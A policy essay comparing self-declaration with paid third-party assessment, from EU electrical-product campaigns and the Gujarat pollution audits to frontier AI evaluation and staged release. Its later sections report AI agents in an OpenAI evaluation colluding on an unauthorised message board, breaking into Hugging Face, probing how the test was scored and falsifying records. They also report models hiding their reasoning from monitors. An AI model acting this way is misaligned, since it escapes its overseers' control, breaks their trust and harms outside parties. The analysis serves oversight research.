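Even a sound test is worth little if the people who run it want a particular result. A maker has a reason to pass its own product, and so does an outside assessor that the maker chooses and pays, because it wants to keep the maker as a customer. There is evidence on how each arrangement works for electrical goods, medical devices and factory pollution, but hardly any of it compares the two directly.

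### When authorities test self-declared products

Every year or two, market surveillance authorities from several European countries choose a kind of electrical product, buy samples and test them for EMC. The *Report on the 14th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2022), from their joint working group EMC ADCO, covers USB hubs, which give a computer extra sockets. Authorities in 14 countries examined 78 types of hub, priced from €1.82 to €189.99. They asked for each maker's declaration of conformity and measured the hub's emissions against the harmonised standard named in the declaration. They also checked formalities such as the CE mark and the maker's address.

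The table gives the results of eight campaigns. The last column shows the share of products that passed on both emissions and paperwork.

| Product | Period | Types tested for emissions | Met emission limits | Paperwork in order | Passed on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LED lighting** | 2011 | 166 | 61% | 29% | 17% |
| **Solar inverters** | 2014 | 54 | 33% | 38% | 9% |
| **LED floodlights** | 2016–17 | 85 | 41% | 46% | 2% (electrical safety included) |
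| **Induction hobs** | 2016–17 | 48 | 69% | 71% | 51% |
| **Solar inverters** | 2019 | 12 | 25% | 33% | 8% |
| **LED lighting** | 2019–20 | 97 | 75% | 55% | 40% |
| **Microwave ovens** | 2020–21 | 62 | 79% | 69% | 61% |
| **USB hubs** | 2021–22 | 78 | 63% | 66% | 47% |

Microwave ovens did best, but 13 of the 62 types still exceeded a limit. According to EMC ADCO's *Report on the 13th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2021), five gave off too much radio noise, three put too much disturbance onto the mains, four made the supply voltage fluctuate too much, and one had too strong a magnetic field. The report gives the share that passed every check as 61% in one place and 68% in another. Laptop power supplies did much worse, with only 24% of 136 products passing overall in EMC ADCO's *5th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2012/2013*.

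Makers had probably declared nearly all of these products compliant without using a notified body, since using one is optional and the European Commission found in its evaluation of EMC law that makers generally preferred not to. EMC ADCO's results don't separate out any products that a notified body had examined.

The authorities made no allowance for measurement uncertainty when they compared their readings with the limits, so a few borderline products may have passed or failed by luck. That can't explain failure rates of 20 to 75%. Most of these makers had signed a declaration that cited the standard, and for the products that failed, that declaration was wrong. Those products could, in theory, still have met the law's essential requirements.

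### Faulty papers and faulty products

The overall figures look alarming partly because they count paperwork faults, such as missing addresses, together with excess emissions. In EMC ADCO's *Report on the 12th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020), 75% of LED lighting products met the emission limits and 55% had their paperwork in order. If the two kinds of fault were unrelated, about 41% (0.75 × 0.55) would have passed on both, and 40% did. Lamps with a faulty declaration met the emission limits slightly more often than lamps with a correct one (85% against 77%).

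USB hubs showed the opposite pattern. Of the hubs with a correct declaration, 84% met the limits, compared with 30% of those with a faulty one.

Six of the campaigns in the table (all but those on floodlights and microwave ovens) allow the same comparison. Together they give the following totals:

| Maker's declaration | Products | Met emission limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 249 | 173 (69%) |
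| **Supplied but faulty** | 112 | 58 (52%) |
| **Not supplied** | 94 | 47 (50%) |

A maker that can't produce a proper declaration is more likely to have a noisy product, but about three in ten products with a flawless declaration were also too noisy. Powerline adapters, which send data through household wiring, were an extreme case. In EMC ADCO's *10th EMC Market Surveillance Campaign 2018*, 87% of the declarations were in order, but only 21% of the adapters passed the technical tests.

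An official who checks only the declaration will therefore miss many bad products. People who work with the directive told the European Commission that authorities in some countries carry out few physical tests and rely too heavily on documents. A developer's safety report on an AI model deserves the same caution. A careful, complete report is mild evidence of a careful developer, but someone still has to test the model.

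### What the failure rates can't show

These rates are a poor guide to electrical goods in general, because the authorities usually chose categories they already suspected. EMC ADCO's *Final Report on the 4th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* explains that several authorities had received numerous complaints about LED lamps disturbing radio reception. Within a category, though, the authorities mostly tried to sample fairly, taking products from the whole price range and from all origins, so the results are a rough guide to LED lamps or USB hubs.

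In the floodlight campaign, by contrast, the authorities looked for individual products that seemed likely to fail, such as those with unfamiliar brands, suspicious labels or odd prices, according to EMC and LVD ADCO's *Report on the Joint Cross-Border EMC and LVD Market Surveillance Campaign* (2017). Citing its 41% pass rate as typical, even of floodlights, would therefore be unfair to makers.

The campaigns also count each type of product once, however many the maker sells. If the most popular hubs are the best ones, far fewer than 37% of the hubs on people's desks exceed the limits. If the cheap, noisy ones sell best, the true share is higher. (Price was no help to buyers in this case, as EMC ADCO found no correlation between a hub's price and its compliance.)

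Some samples are very small. EMC ADCO's *Report on the 11th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2020) covers just 12 solar inverters, of which three met the emission limits. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%, so the result is not evidence of a decline from the 33% found in 2014. The improvement in LED lighting from 61% to 75% is more convincing. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. Makers could self-declare throughout that period, so a product category with poor compliance can evidently improve without compulsory independent certification.

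An outside check before sale would catch only some causes of failure. After the 2011 campaign, EMC ADCO suggested that some makers had ignored interference when designing their lamps and that others had changed the product afterwards. A certifier would catch the careless design, but not necessarily the later change. EMC ADCO also found dealers who imported lamps and sold them under their own brand without knowing, or without caring, that EMC rules applied. Distant suppliers weren't the only ones at fault. In EMC ADCO's *Report on the 6th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2014), 32 of the 55 solar inverters came from the EU or Switzerland, and only five of those 32 passed every check.

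EMC ADCO's *Report on the 8th Joint Cross-Border EMC Market Surveillance Campaign* (2017) describes the induction hobs' 51% overall pass rate as the best of any campaign so far. That is still low for products whose makers had all claimed full compliance.

### Products that pass and still interfere

Sometimes it makes no difference who does the assessment, because the standard has a gap. Microwave ovens heat food at about 2.45 GHz, in a band that Wi-Fi also uses, and the standard sets no limit on their emissions there. The authorities measured 26 ovens at three metres and found an average of 112 dBµV/m. This is 52 dB above the 60 dBµV/m limit that applies at other frequencies in the range, or about 400 times the field strength. EMC ADCO warned that the ovens could disturb Wi-Fi equipment up to about three metres away, but a maker or a notified body applying the standard would pass them.

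The 2011 campaign found a similar gap. LED lamps were distorting the mains current, which the standard limited for low-power fluorescent lamps but not for LEDs. When the authorities applied the fluorescent limits to 116 LED products, 54 failed. They asked for a change to the standard, and a 2019 edition extended the limits to lighting of 5 watts and above. An independent assessor can catch a maker that misapplies a standard, but somebody has to look beyond the standard to find what it omits. Most of the work in assessing frontier AI is of this second kind, because standards for it barely exist.

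### Products that an outsider had to approve

The EU also tests many kinds of goods through a separate programme, the Joint Actions on Compliance of Products (JACOP). In its 2024 round, 34% of 407 products met every requirement. Makers may declare some of these products compliant themselves, while others need an outsider's approval. The table compares some of each, ignoring faults in labels and instructions.

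| Product | Who must assess it before sale | Passed technical tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Electric motors** | Maker | 17 of 17 |
| **Refrigerators** | Maker | 17 of 18 |
| **LED tubes** | Maker | 10 of 58 |
| **Solid-fuel boilers** | Maker | 1 of 10 |
| **Dental implants** | Notified body | 7 of 7 |
| **Detonators and boosters** | Notified body | 15 of 23 |
| **Refillable gas cylinders** | Notified body | 11 of 19 |
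| **Scales for shops and jewellers, bought online** | Notified body | 1 of 14 |
| **Child car seats** | National approval authority | 1 of 12 |

Results in both groups range from nearly perfect to very poor, but certifiers may still make a difference. The authorities generally picked products they considered risky, and JACOP warns that its results don't represent the market. The tests also varied widely, from crashing car seats to measuring refrigerators' electricity use. Some of the failed products may never have been assessed by a certifier. Two more sets of scales lacked the required mark, and across all categories only 23% of online purchases met every requirement, compared with 39% of those from shops.

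(Many of the scales failed when exposed to radio waves, so a phone beside the till might affect what a customer pays. This is an EMC immunity problem, in a product that a notified body should have assessed.)

Five of the six certified lifeboats in JACOP failed stability tests. The authorities wanted to know whether boats that already met the international code would stay stable when lightly loaded, with the weight on one side. They now plan to tell the International Maritime Organization about possible gaps in the code. As with the microwave ovens, the certifiers may have correctly applied an inadequate rule.

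The following year's tests included radio-controlled toys (European Commission, 2026). Spielwarenmesse's *EU testing finds majority of radio controlled toys fail interference standards* reports that 71 of 88 toys were non-compliant, mainly because they transmitted too strongly or on frequencies they shouldn't have used. The conditional rule in radio law didn't prevent these failures either.

### The certifier that announced its visits

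Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had to have a notified body approve its quality system and keep checking it, rather than rely on self-declaration. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. In 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. By then, surgeons had put the company's implants into several hundred thousand women around the world.

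TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The certifier did not test the implants or check the company's purchase records, which might have shown that PIP was buying too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the medical devices directive to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. They had to take every step necessary to fulfil their obligations only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide whether a patient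 could claim damages from one.

That duty was somewhat circular, because the certifier had to look harder once it had evidence, but in PIP's case much of the evidence was in places where it didn't have to look. EU legislators changed this in 2017 with the Medical Devices Regulation, which requires notified bodies to visit makers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their devices.

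The case of the breast implant maker PIP shows that an outside check offers little protection against a dishonest company when the assessor announces its visits and looks only at what the company presents. An AI developer could likewise give an assessor a version of its model with better safeguards than the one it releases. The case is often cited as proof that certifiers go easy on clients whose fees they depend on, but it doesn't quite show that, because PIP deceived its certifier. PIP could have deceived the public even more easily under self-declaration.

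In November 2011 the European Commission proposed revising nine product directives, including the EMC directive, partly because, it said, national authorities differed in how they designated notified bodies and some of those bodies were of poor quality. If one country designates a weak body, makers anywhere in the Union can use it, and its certificates are valid in every member state. The proposal led to the stricter rules for notified bodies in the 2014 EMC directive. But a general finding that some bodies were poor doesn't show how often they passed bad products, or whether makers would have assessed those products better themselves.

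### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on paid outsiders comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, as manufacturers do with notified bodies. The auditors needed the regulator's certification, so in principle they risked losing it if they lied.

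Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years, while the rest carried on as before.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

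The old system was largely a sham. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it didn't. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

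Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully in the plants under the new one, where the plant was no longer their customer and somebody might check their work. This rules out incompetence as the main explanation for the less truthful reports, because the same people used the same instruments under both systems.

The comparison with AI has limits. Chimney smoke is measured in an agreed unit and has a legal limit, so the engineers could tell when an auditor was wrong. If two assessors disagree about whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a third measurement may not settle it. The auditors in Gujarat also worked under a weak regulator and received little public attention, whereas a frontier AI assessor that missed something serious might never recover its reputation. But an AI assessor can please a client without lying outright, by choosing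 a slightly easier test.

### METR corrects Anthropic

In November 2026, METR, an outside non-profit evaluator, publicly corrected Anthropic, a leading AI developer. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The speed-up matters for safety because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and a company whose models improve faster than expected has less time to prepare safeguards.

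Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the extra speed probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found that the company had understated the acceleration.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic said it based this decision on the progress it expected from future models, and it did not cite what it had observed in current ones. Given the timing, METR's assessment may have influenced the decision, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would have decided the same without it.

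This is probably the clearest example so far of what an outsider can add. Anthropic's staff knew far more about their models than METR did and still understated the acceleration. They need not have been dishonest, because a company that has watched its research speed up month by month may be slow to revise its view.

But the public can't check most of METR's case. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the published version, arguing that it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, and a regulator might have agreed to the same cuts, but readers must now trust METR instead of Anthropic. Engineers in Gujarat could remeasure the same chimney, whereas a second outsider checking METR's work would need the same access to Anthropic's data, which only Anthropic could grant voluntarily.

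### Who pays, who chooses and who is available

A company can influence its assessor through access as well as payment. METR has a policy of not taking money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This policy removes the most obvious problem in Gujarat. But in a voluntary assessment, the developer still decides whom to invite, what they may see, what they may publish and whether to invite them again. An assessor that depends on access could become as cautious as one that depends on fees. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that this hasn't happened to METR, but that is one assessor and one developer, and the public doesn't hear about the assessors a developer chose not to invite.

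A public institute such as the UK AI Security Institute has its own budget and can disagree openly with a developer, as it did over the newer Claude models. But without legal powers, it too needs the developer's cooperation for anything beyond ordinary use of the model.

Access makes a large difference to what an assessor can find. Someone with the public version of a model can try to misuse it, but METR needed internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's research was moving, and could not have produced that figure by using Claude. Most of the outside evaluators that Brundage and colleagues described had only an ordinary user's access.

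Outsiders also make mistakes. An outside partner's error led to all four break-ins that Anthropic found in its test records. An assessor needs independence, good security and technical skill, and few organisations have all three. Frontier AI has no pool of assessors comparable to the 24 notified bodies for the EU's radio cybersecurity rules.

The shortage creates conflicts of interest even where no money changes hands. METR has assessed Anthropic, advises the EU's AI Office and employs some of the people who proposed a system of frontier AI audits. None of this is improper, but if the AI Office wanted METR's work on Anthropic rechecked, it would have to find someone other than its own contractor.

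Random assignment, one of the main changes in Gujarat, is also hard with so few assessors. Suppose five organisations can assess whether a model would help someone make biological weapons. One already works for the developer, one advises the regulator, and one has no staff free for two months. That leaves two to choose from, and the developer can easily guess which it will get. A law requiring outside checks would attract new assessors by giving them steady work, but many of them would be learning on the job in the first years.

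### Payment, selection, rechecking and penalties

The Gujarat experiment shows that the reforms work together, but not which of them are necessary, because Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, who paid and whether anyone checked the auditor's work, all in the same plants. Rechecking might have been enough by itself, because an auditor who expects a second measurement has good reason to report truthfully whoever pays. But it might have failed if plants could still drop an honest auditor the next year.

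The AI Act may eventually provide some evidence on whether it matters who chooses the assessor. For the few AI systems whose third-party assessment falls to the AI Office, the Commission will choose the notified body and the provider will still pay it. If those bodies are stricter than the ones makers choose for themselves, payment probably matters less than people think, though there may be too few cases to tell.

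Penalties are difficult to judge separately because their effect depends on the chance of detection. Suppose the mixer company can save €0.50 per mixer by leaving out a filter, and it sells 100,000 mixers, for a gain of €50,000. If there is a 1% chance that an authority will test the mixer, the fine and other losses would have to exceed €5 million to make cheating unprofitable. At a 10% chance, the threshold falls to €500,000. Authorities can therefore often achieve more by testing more products than by threatening larger fines. The floodlight campaign ended with one recall, 41 withdrawals and 13 sales bans among 90 products, and makers or dealers took 25 of these 55 steps voluntarily. Companies do respond when caught, then, but the results don't show whether others became more honest.

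This evidence doesn't settle whether self-declaration or assessment by a paid outsider is more reliable, because no study has compared the two routes for the same products. The July 2007 change in EMC law doesn't provide that comparison, because it affected only the small minority of makers that hadn't fully applied standards, and all the campaigns in the first table came later.

Authorities could start by recording which products a notified body had examined and comparing the results, but makers choose whether to use one. A careful company might pay for a second opinion, which would make notified bodies look more effective than they are. But consultants told the European Commission that notified bodies are most useful to newcomers with little experience, whose products may well be worse to begin with.

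Assigning reviews by lottery would avoid this. An authority could offer a free notified-body review to a random half of the makers in some category, then buy both groups' products from shops a year later and test them. If 63% of the self-declared products met the limits, as with USB hubs, and the review raised this to 75%, the study would need about 230 products in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At €15,000 a test, that would be expensive, at roughly €7 million, but the result would be useful for many EU product laws.

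Such numbers will never be available for frontier AI, because only a few companies build these models. A regulator could still borrow the part of the Gujarat experiment that needs the fewest assessors. It could randomly pick a few results from each developer's and each outside assessor's safety report and have somebody else repeat the tests with the same access. If it published how often the repeated results agreed with the originals, it would gradually build a record for both kinds of assessor.

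## Does an assessment survive later changes, and can a mistake be undone?

Even an honest assessor with a good test can assess only the model that exists on the day of the test. If the developer changes the model a month later, the result may no longer apply. If the result was wrong from the start, somebody has to notice the mistake and put it right. Both problems are fairly mild for electrical goods, because a lamp rarely changes much after it leaves the factory and its owner can unplug it.

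### A mixer with a new casing

Suppose a workshop buys used food mixers, refurbishes them and sells them. Delaney and van de Zande explain that, under the 1989 EMC directive, a repair left the maker's original assessment in place if it restored the mixer's functions without adding features. Fitting a spare part, even one of a newer design, also left the assessment in place as long as the part didn't worsen the mixer's EMC performance. But if the workshop changed a mixer so much that it performed like a new one, the mixer became "as-new", and the directive applied again when the workshop sold it. The workshop then needed a record of what it had done, an EMC analysis, test results and conclusions. It also had to identify itself as the modifier, on the mixer or in the papers.

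The as-new test is a little crude, because a small change can matter more than a large one. A mixer whose metal casing is replaced with a plastic one, for instance, mixes just as before, but it might interfere with a neighbour's radio because metal may provide much better shielding. The guide partly deals with this, since the original assessment remains valid only if the change doesn't affect the product's conformity. The Council of the European Union's *New Legislative Framework Alignment Package* (2012), a draft of the current directive, rightly focuses on whether a change may affect compliance. If it may, the business that made the change counts as the product's manufacturer and takes on the manufacturer's duties.

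A maker with many variants of a product could also prepare for changes. It could describe all the variants and later enhancements in a technical file and have a competent body evaluate the file. The product then stayed compliant when the maker introduced the enhancements.

### Expiry dates and Belgium's objection

These rules mostly apply when a product is sold. If an owner fits a plastic casing to a mixer for their own kitchen, nobody reassesses it, because the owner isn't selling anything. Mixers also change without anyone touching them, as connections corrode and filter components age.

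In its 2023 evaluation, the European Commission acknowledged that old equipment can become non-compliant and very noisy, and it discussed setting a maximum lifetime for products. Stakeholders, notably industry, objected that makers must already allow for degradation before they sell a product, and that the directive covers placing products on the market, not the end of their lives. They also doubted that authorities had the resources to monitor older products. This last objection is the strongest, because the authorities test so few new products.

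Belgium had raised the underlying problem in 2012. The Council's draft included a passage limiting the directive to products new to the Union market. Belgium entered a reservation, arguing that under EMC law "products have to comply permanently" and not only when they go on sale. This is plainly right as a matter of physics, since a radio suffers from the noise that a mixer makes today. But it is hard to find somebody to carry out a permanent duty, because the maker no longer has the mixer and the owner has no antenna or measuring receiver to test it with.

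A hosted AI model stays under the developer's control. The developer can retest it at any time and usually makes the changes itself. It is therefore reasonable to require a company that hosts a model to keep it compliant permanently, though the same requirement would be awkward for a company that makes mixers.

### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The AI Act has its own version of the as-new test for high-risk AI systems. A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The guide to conformity assessment by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, reproduces Article 43(4), which requires the new assessment even if the system stays with the organisation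 already using it. The Act therefore has no exemption like the one for the owner who alters a mixer at home.

If a system goes on learning after release, the provider can describe the expected changes in its original documentation. Those changes then don't count as substantial, so they don't require a new assessment. This resembles the old technical file, except that a competent body had to evaluate that file, whereas most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own systems.

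The Act is less clear about how significant a change must be to require a new assessment. Article 3(23) covers changes that affect compliance, while Recital 128 covers those that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. Nearly any update may affect compliance, so providers who followed the recital literally would be reassessing their systems constantly. The article is narrower, but a provider often can't tell whether a change has affected compliance without repeating much of the assessment.

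Philosophers have long debated when a thing that changes remains the same thing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies this question to an AI system that sorts a hospital's emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and changes how the system explains its decisions. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. The provider insists that it is still the same system, with stable accuracy, but many clinicians find the new explanations useless and want a full reassessment.

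In Ferrario's view, a system remains the same only if it keeps the same function, the same list of requirements for working properly (such as accuracy, fairness and explainability), and the same overall level on those requirements. The level moves in steps, so a slight dip in accuracy leaves it unchanged, while a fall from "high" to "medium" would prompt a new assessment. The fairness constraints and new explanations altered the triage system's list of requirements, so it would count as a new system unless the provider had planned for the changes.

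Relying on an overall level is the weak part of this approach for a frontier model. Ferrario would tolerate a temporary decline in one respect if the others stay high, which is sensible when a system explains itself slightly less well than before. But if a model became more accurate and also started helping people make nerve agents, the improvement should not offset the danger. The model's function is also of little help in judging a change, since "answering questions" covers almost anything. Ferrario accepts that anticipating every permissible change is "practically untenable", and thinks the problem is especially acute for generative AI.

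The rule on substantial modification doesn't apply to a frontier model on its own, which has no conformity assessment to repeat. But whoever assessed the model will still want to know how long the result stays valid.

### One model, three changes

Suppose a developer tests whether its new hosted model can break into a company's network. The model has no tools, so a tester runs the commands it writes. Each attempt ends after an hour. All 50 attempts fail, so the developer can rule out a success rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%, with 95% confidence. An assessor accepts this result, and the model goes on sale. The developer then changes three things.

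**New tools.** The developer gives the model a web browser and a terminal in which it can run its own code. The weights are unchanged, so anyone who defines a model by its weights would call it the same model. But it can now look up known flaws, try an attack, read the error message and try again, much faster than a tester could type, so the 50 failures are poor evidence about this version. Under the 1989 directive, a maker that added an electromagnetically relevant component to a computer system had to check the worst-case configuration again, and adding a terminal to a model is surely a comparable change. Some of the old assessment still applies, such as the findings on how well the company protects the weights against theft.

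**Further training.** Next, the developer trains the model to be a better programmer. Strictly speaking, every test result now describes a model that is no longer on sale. The change might be harmless, but training can change behaviour unintentionally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during one training run, agents increasingly probed systems that were out of bounds and shared data with each other without permission. An assessment from early in that run would have been too favourable by the end. The developer in the example should at least repeat a sample of its tests, and then the rest if the sample's results have changed.

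**A longer working time.** Finally, the developer raises the time limit from one hour to 24. This changes one setting, and hardly anyone would call the result a new model. If each hour is like a fresh attempt, a success rate of 5.8% an hour becomes 1 − 0.942²⁴, or about 76%, over a day. The original test didn't rule that out. The hours aren't really independent, since a model that is stuck may stay stuck and one that makes progress can build on it. Extra time can also affect a model's conduct. OpenAI found that some of its agents turned to riskier methods as they put more effort into tasks they couldn't solve.

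The developer could have avoided two of these problems by testing the model with tools and a 24-hour limit before release. The retrained model didn't exist yet, so the developer could only commit, in the original file, to a procedure for handling it, such as repeating the tests and withdrawing the update if the success rate passed a stated figure.

To find out how often such changes matter, an outsider could run the full assessment after every update that a developer classed as minor and check whether any conclusion changed. If none of 100 minor updates changed a conclusion, the true share would probably be below 3%, and it would be reasonable to keep relying on the old assessments. If ten of them did, the developer's judgement of which updates are minor would be very unreliable.

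### Switching off a model and undoing the harm

An outdated or mistaken assessment matters less if people can correct it in time, and EMC law relies heavily on this. Interference normally has no lasting effect once its source is switched off, although the light bulbs near Glasgow could have done lasting harm if a pilot had missed an urgent instruction because of them.

| | How somebody can stop it | What remains afterwards |
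|---|---|---|
| **Noisy lamp** | The owner unplugs it; an authority orders its withdrawal | Usually nothing |
| **Hosted model that gives wrong answers** | The developer changes it or switches it off | Bad decisions, many of which users can correct |
| **Hosted model that reveals a dangerous method or private data** | The same | The method or the data, in other people's hands |
| **Published weights** | Nobody can stop every copy | Working copies, with or without safeguards |

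A hosted model is in one way easier to correct than a lamp, because the developer can switch it off for every customer at once, while a lamp maker has to find its customers first. But if someone has already learned from the model how to grow a dangerous pathogen, they will still know how after it is switched off.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer switch the model off, and users can train the safeguards out of their copies. The rule that treats whoever modifies a product as its manufacturer would be hard to enforce here. It works for a workshop with a business address, but a person who alters a downloaded model at home needn't tell anybody. The original assessment also has to hold up against tools and techniques invented years later, since people can apply them to the old weights.

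Publishing a model's weights has advantages for safety. Anyone can examine the model without asking the developer for access, which most outside evaluators get little of. A model well behind the frontier may also add little to what criminals can already obtain. But the developer can host the model for a while before deciding whether to publish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that six months of hosted use would reveal four out of five such faults. Publishing immediately carries a 5% risk of releasing a faulty model that can't be recalled. Waiting six months cuts the risk to about 1%. Some delay looks worthwhile whenever hosted use is likely to reveal many of a model's faults.

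### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest recent example of a harmful mistake happened before any release, in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit software flaws and retrieve a piece of data as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board went on to attack Hugging Face.

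The agents seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored more than to steal answers. They had already found a way to generate the required data, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for this investigation, looking mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July. As usual, METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the investigation's scope. So it is good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of how easily OpenAI could have stopped them.

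OpenAI's own account fills part of that gap, dating the first message between agents to 12 May, during training, and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that responders traced it to agents using a message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the software service that hosted the board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new board.

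OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and 22 days after the alarm. It presumably could have stopped the agents at any time, but the leaders who dealt with the crash didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance. A bulb stays out once somebody removes it, but these agents replaced what OpenAI had erased, so the first repair didn't last.

Some of the harm may be permanent. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and some of them copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face can cancel a stolen password, but it is much harder to confirm that nobody downloaded the data while it was public.

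### What a certificate would have covered

An internal research model did most of the attacking. OpenAI did not intend to release it, so nobody would have applied for a certificate even if the law had required one from an outside body before release.

Greenblatt attributes about 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A certificate would normally have covered that model with the safeguards customers get, but OpenAI ran the evaluation with reduced safeguards. Ferrario points out that the AI Act has no test of its own for whether two high-risk systems in use at the same time count as the same system. If a law on models had a similar gap, it would be unclear whether findings about the public version applied to the laboratory version.

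This is awkward for supporters of testing before release, because the attack began in a test with lowered safeguards, and an assessor has to lower a model's safeguards to learn what it can do. More tests mean more chances of an accident. A certificate for the test environment would have been more useful here, covering how well the company isolates its agents, who watches them and who can stop a run. The assessor would have to issue it before the test, and preferably before training, since the first messages date from training.

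Legislators can easily miss this stage too. On 23 July two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on a government order. But developers would have to report only serious events that happened outside structured testing, so they might not have had to report the break-in the sponsors cited.

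### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some people there want to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. The sources may not be typical, since contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter, but OpenAI's break-in makes the worry about control easy to believe.

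A strict check before release could encourage companies to keep models for internal use, because a model that is never released never needs a certificate. The company could still use the model for research and sell the results, so an unreleased model could have large effects on the world.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If so, the first important check should come before wide internal use. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was such a check, but it missed the most concerning behaviour, perhaps because it was too short or because some behaviour appears only in real work.

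### Releasing a model in stages

The best reply to all this is that developers can release a model gradually, first to a few staff, then to trusted partners, then to customers under close monitoring, and publish the weights last, if at all. At every stage before the last, they can stop and go back. An imperfect assessment is then tolerable, because each stage limits how many people are exposed to the assessment's mistakes.

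Real use also provides far more evidence than a benchmark. If 1,000 partners each make 100 requests a day for 30 days, the developer can learn from three million requests. That is enough to reveal a failure as rare as one in a million, if somebody recognises it. But trusted partners are unlikely to use the model as criminals would, so this stage will reveal accidents much more reliably than misuse.

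The argument also depends on monitoring. OpenAI eventually caught its agents. It then quarantined the research model's weights, delayed training runs and put more computing power into monitoring agents' written reasoning. It says the attack did not affect its customers' data. But monitoring depends on accurate records, and METR found that agents had falsified part of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people watching.

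For most faults, gradual release with monitoring is probably still the right approach. If a model misreports its work or deletes the wrong file, a developer can find the pattern among early users and fix it before millions of people are affected. But some harms are intolerable even once, such as help with a pathogen that then spreads, so relying on gradual release to catch them would be a mistake. The developer has to rule them out, as far as it can, before the first stage at which they could happen.

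How far to rely on correction depends partly on its speed, which developers could measure. They could plant a harmless fault in a model at each stage, without telling the staff who monitor it, and record how long those staff take to notice the fault and then to stop the model. A company that regularly did both within an hour would have a strong case for a lighter check beforehand, unlike one that took 22 days to act on an alarm.

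Records of real incidents would also help. METR has documented dozens across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst in depth. The log should include faults that people caught early, because a list of disasters can't show how often correction works. It would also be better if the log were compulsory. METR acknowledges that while drafting its report on OpenAI, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this worry influenced some of its judgement calls.

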